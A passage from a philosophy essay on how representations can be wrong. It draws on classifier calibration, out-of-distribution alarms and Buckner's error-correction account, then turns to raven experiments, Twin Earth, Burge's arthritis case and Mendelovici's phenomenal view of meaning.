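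Engineers call a classifier well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of 1,000 pictures that such a classifier labels with a probability of 0.7, about 700 labels will match the record and 300 won't. The probability doesn't identify which 300 are wrong, so low confidence gives the chance of an error without detecting one.

An out-of-distribution alarm flags pictures unlike those used in training. For example, a program can measure how far the network's encoding of a new picture is from its encodings of the training pictures, and flag the picture if the distance exceeds some threshold. The alarm responds to how unusual a picture is, and many unusual pictures get correct labels. It might flag a shaved rabbit that was correctly labeled "rabbit". It might also miss a plush rabbit mislabeled "rabbit" if the toy looks much like the training pictures.

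Comparing two classifiers' labels comes closer to detecting errors. Suppose each classifier mislabels 10 pictures in every 100, and their errors are independent. On average, 18 pictures will be mislabelled by exactly one classifier and one picture by both. Their disagreements would reveal nearly all the mislabelled pictures, but not which classifier was wrong. If both learned from the same badly labelled pictures, though, they might make the same 10 errors and never disagree.

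Even a disagreement between two labels shows an error only if both are about the same thing, and on the pixel reading they are not. Likewise, a conflict between the engine's two speed indicators reveals an error only because both are about speed. These checks can therefore find errors against a standard, but something else has to supply that standard.

### Errors about inputs and errors about ducks

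Buckner hopes that error correction will help to supply the standard, but his system compares predicted inputs with actual inputs. When a decoy duck stays silent, the system detects that the predicted sound is missing. It could do that without representing ducks, so its state may be only about a pattern of sights and sounds.

His best evidence against this comes from an experiment on ravens he ran with Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber. Ravens hide food, and they hide it more quickly when a rival is watching. Sceptics had argued that they respond only to visible cues, such as where the rival's head is pointing, and have no concept of seeing. The researchers first taught ravens to look through a peephole and steal food that a person was hiding on the other side. Later the ravens hid food in a room with an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They could see no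 rival, but they behaved as they did when one was watching.

Buckner concludes that the ravens had represented seeing all along, since they could connect a new cue with seeing when no head or eyes were visible. Some sceptics object that the ravens might have learned only that peepholes go with stolen food, which needn't involve the idea of seeing. Still, the experiment suggests how a system could have a state that isn't tied to a fixed list of inputs. If a robot learned about rabbits from photographs and then began to use body heat and tracks in the snow to find them, it would be hard to argue that its state was only about a certain look.

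This still doesn't entirely rule out the inputs as what the state is about. If an engineer fed the robot the same signals from a computer simulation, it would make the same predictions and revisions. Buckner's definition includes the environment, so he can say that the state is about rabbits in one case and simulated rabbits in the other. But the robot could not detect that difference, and an externalist would explain it the same way.

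### Mistakes that nobody could find

A perfect decoy would quack, grow feathers and pass every other test the system could ever carry out, so nothing would lead the system to revise its duck state. Buckner accepts the consequence that we shouldn't attribute content that draws finer distinctions than the system could ever learn to make. If the state covers both ducks and perfect decoys, the system makes no mistake when it applies that state to a decoy. The disjunction problem therefore remains, but only for differences that the system could never learn to detect.

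Applied to people, this result conflicts with the usual view that Oscar was wrong. He could not have distinguished XYZ from water by himself, however long he practised. Buckner suggests that language and shared theories may support a further kind of content, because people can correct one another and pass on what they learn. Chemists could eventually have told Oscar's community about the difference. That would explain why he was wrong without using his own senses as the standard, but it also means that some kinds of content do not require a single system to be able to detect its own errors.

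People also make particular errors that nobody will ever detect. If someone in 1850 took a hare for a rabbit and never mentioned it, no evidence may remain, but the thought was still false. Such cases don't refute Buckner or Bickhard as long as they require only that a system can detect some errors of a given kind, which the person in 1850 could have done by learning to recognise hares.

Some human errors persist even after people discover them. A straight stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. If every state with content had to change in response to evidence of error, this appearance would have no content and so could not mislead anyone. Buckner can avoid that conclusion by attributing a simpler kind of content to simple visual states, as he does for the frog. But then a state can be wrong without being open to correction, and Bickhard's demand no longer applies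 to all representation.

### What a subject takes herself to mean

Some philosophers look for the standard in conscious thought. Buckner describes Angela Mendelovici's view that what a thought means can depend on what the thinker takes it to mean. A woman glances at a lawn and thinks "rabbit", with little more in mind than the word and a vague image. If she considered the alternatives, she would say she meant a living animal, and that neither hares nor toys would count. On this view, her thought has this fuller meaning because she is disposed to spell it out in this way. If the thing on the lawn is a plush toy, her thought is wrong by a standard she would recognise as her own.

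Burge's patient is a good test of the view. He was ready to accept the doctor's correction, so after considering everything he would have taken "arthritis" to mean a disease of the joints. A more stubborn man might permanently reject the doctor's definition. On Mendelovici's account, it seems this man would mean something else by the word and could be right about his thigh, whereas Burge could still judge him by the community's meaning.

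Kripke's objection to dispositional theories also applies to Mendelovici's account. It relies on the judgements a person would settle on after reflection, so Mendelovici has to explain what makes that reflection good enough.

If a standard does require such a subject, an ordinary classifier has no standard of its own. It has no thoughts about whether plush toys count as rabbits, so the meaning of its label comes from the people who recorded or read it. Neither learning from prediction errors nor being able to answer questions would be enough to change this. A chatbot may reply that a toy is not a real rabbit, but it learned from text in which people say such things, so its reply doesn't show that it has consciously considered the matter.

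The requirement raises a problem, because people seem to correct some errors without noticing them, as in the experiments with masked signals. Anyone who accepts the requirement has to say either that these corrections involve no misrepresentation or that they involve another kind of content. The second answer would allow unconscious processes to have their own standards, and a defender would then have to explain why only unconscious processes in conscious beings can have them.
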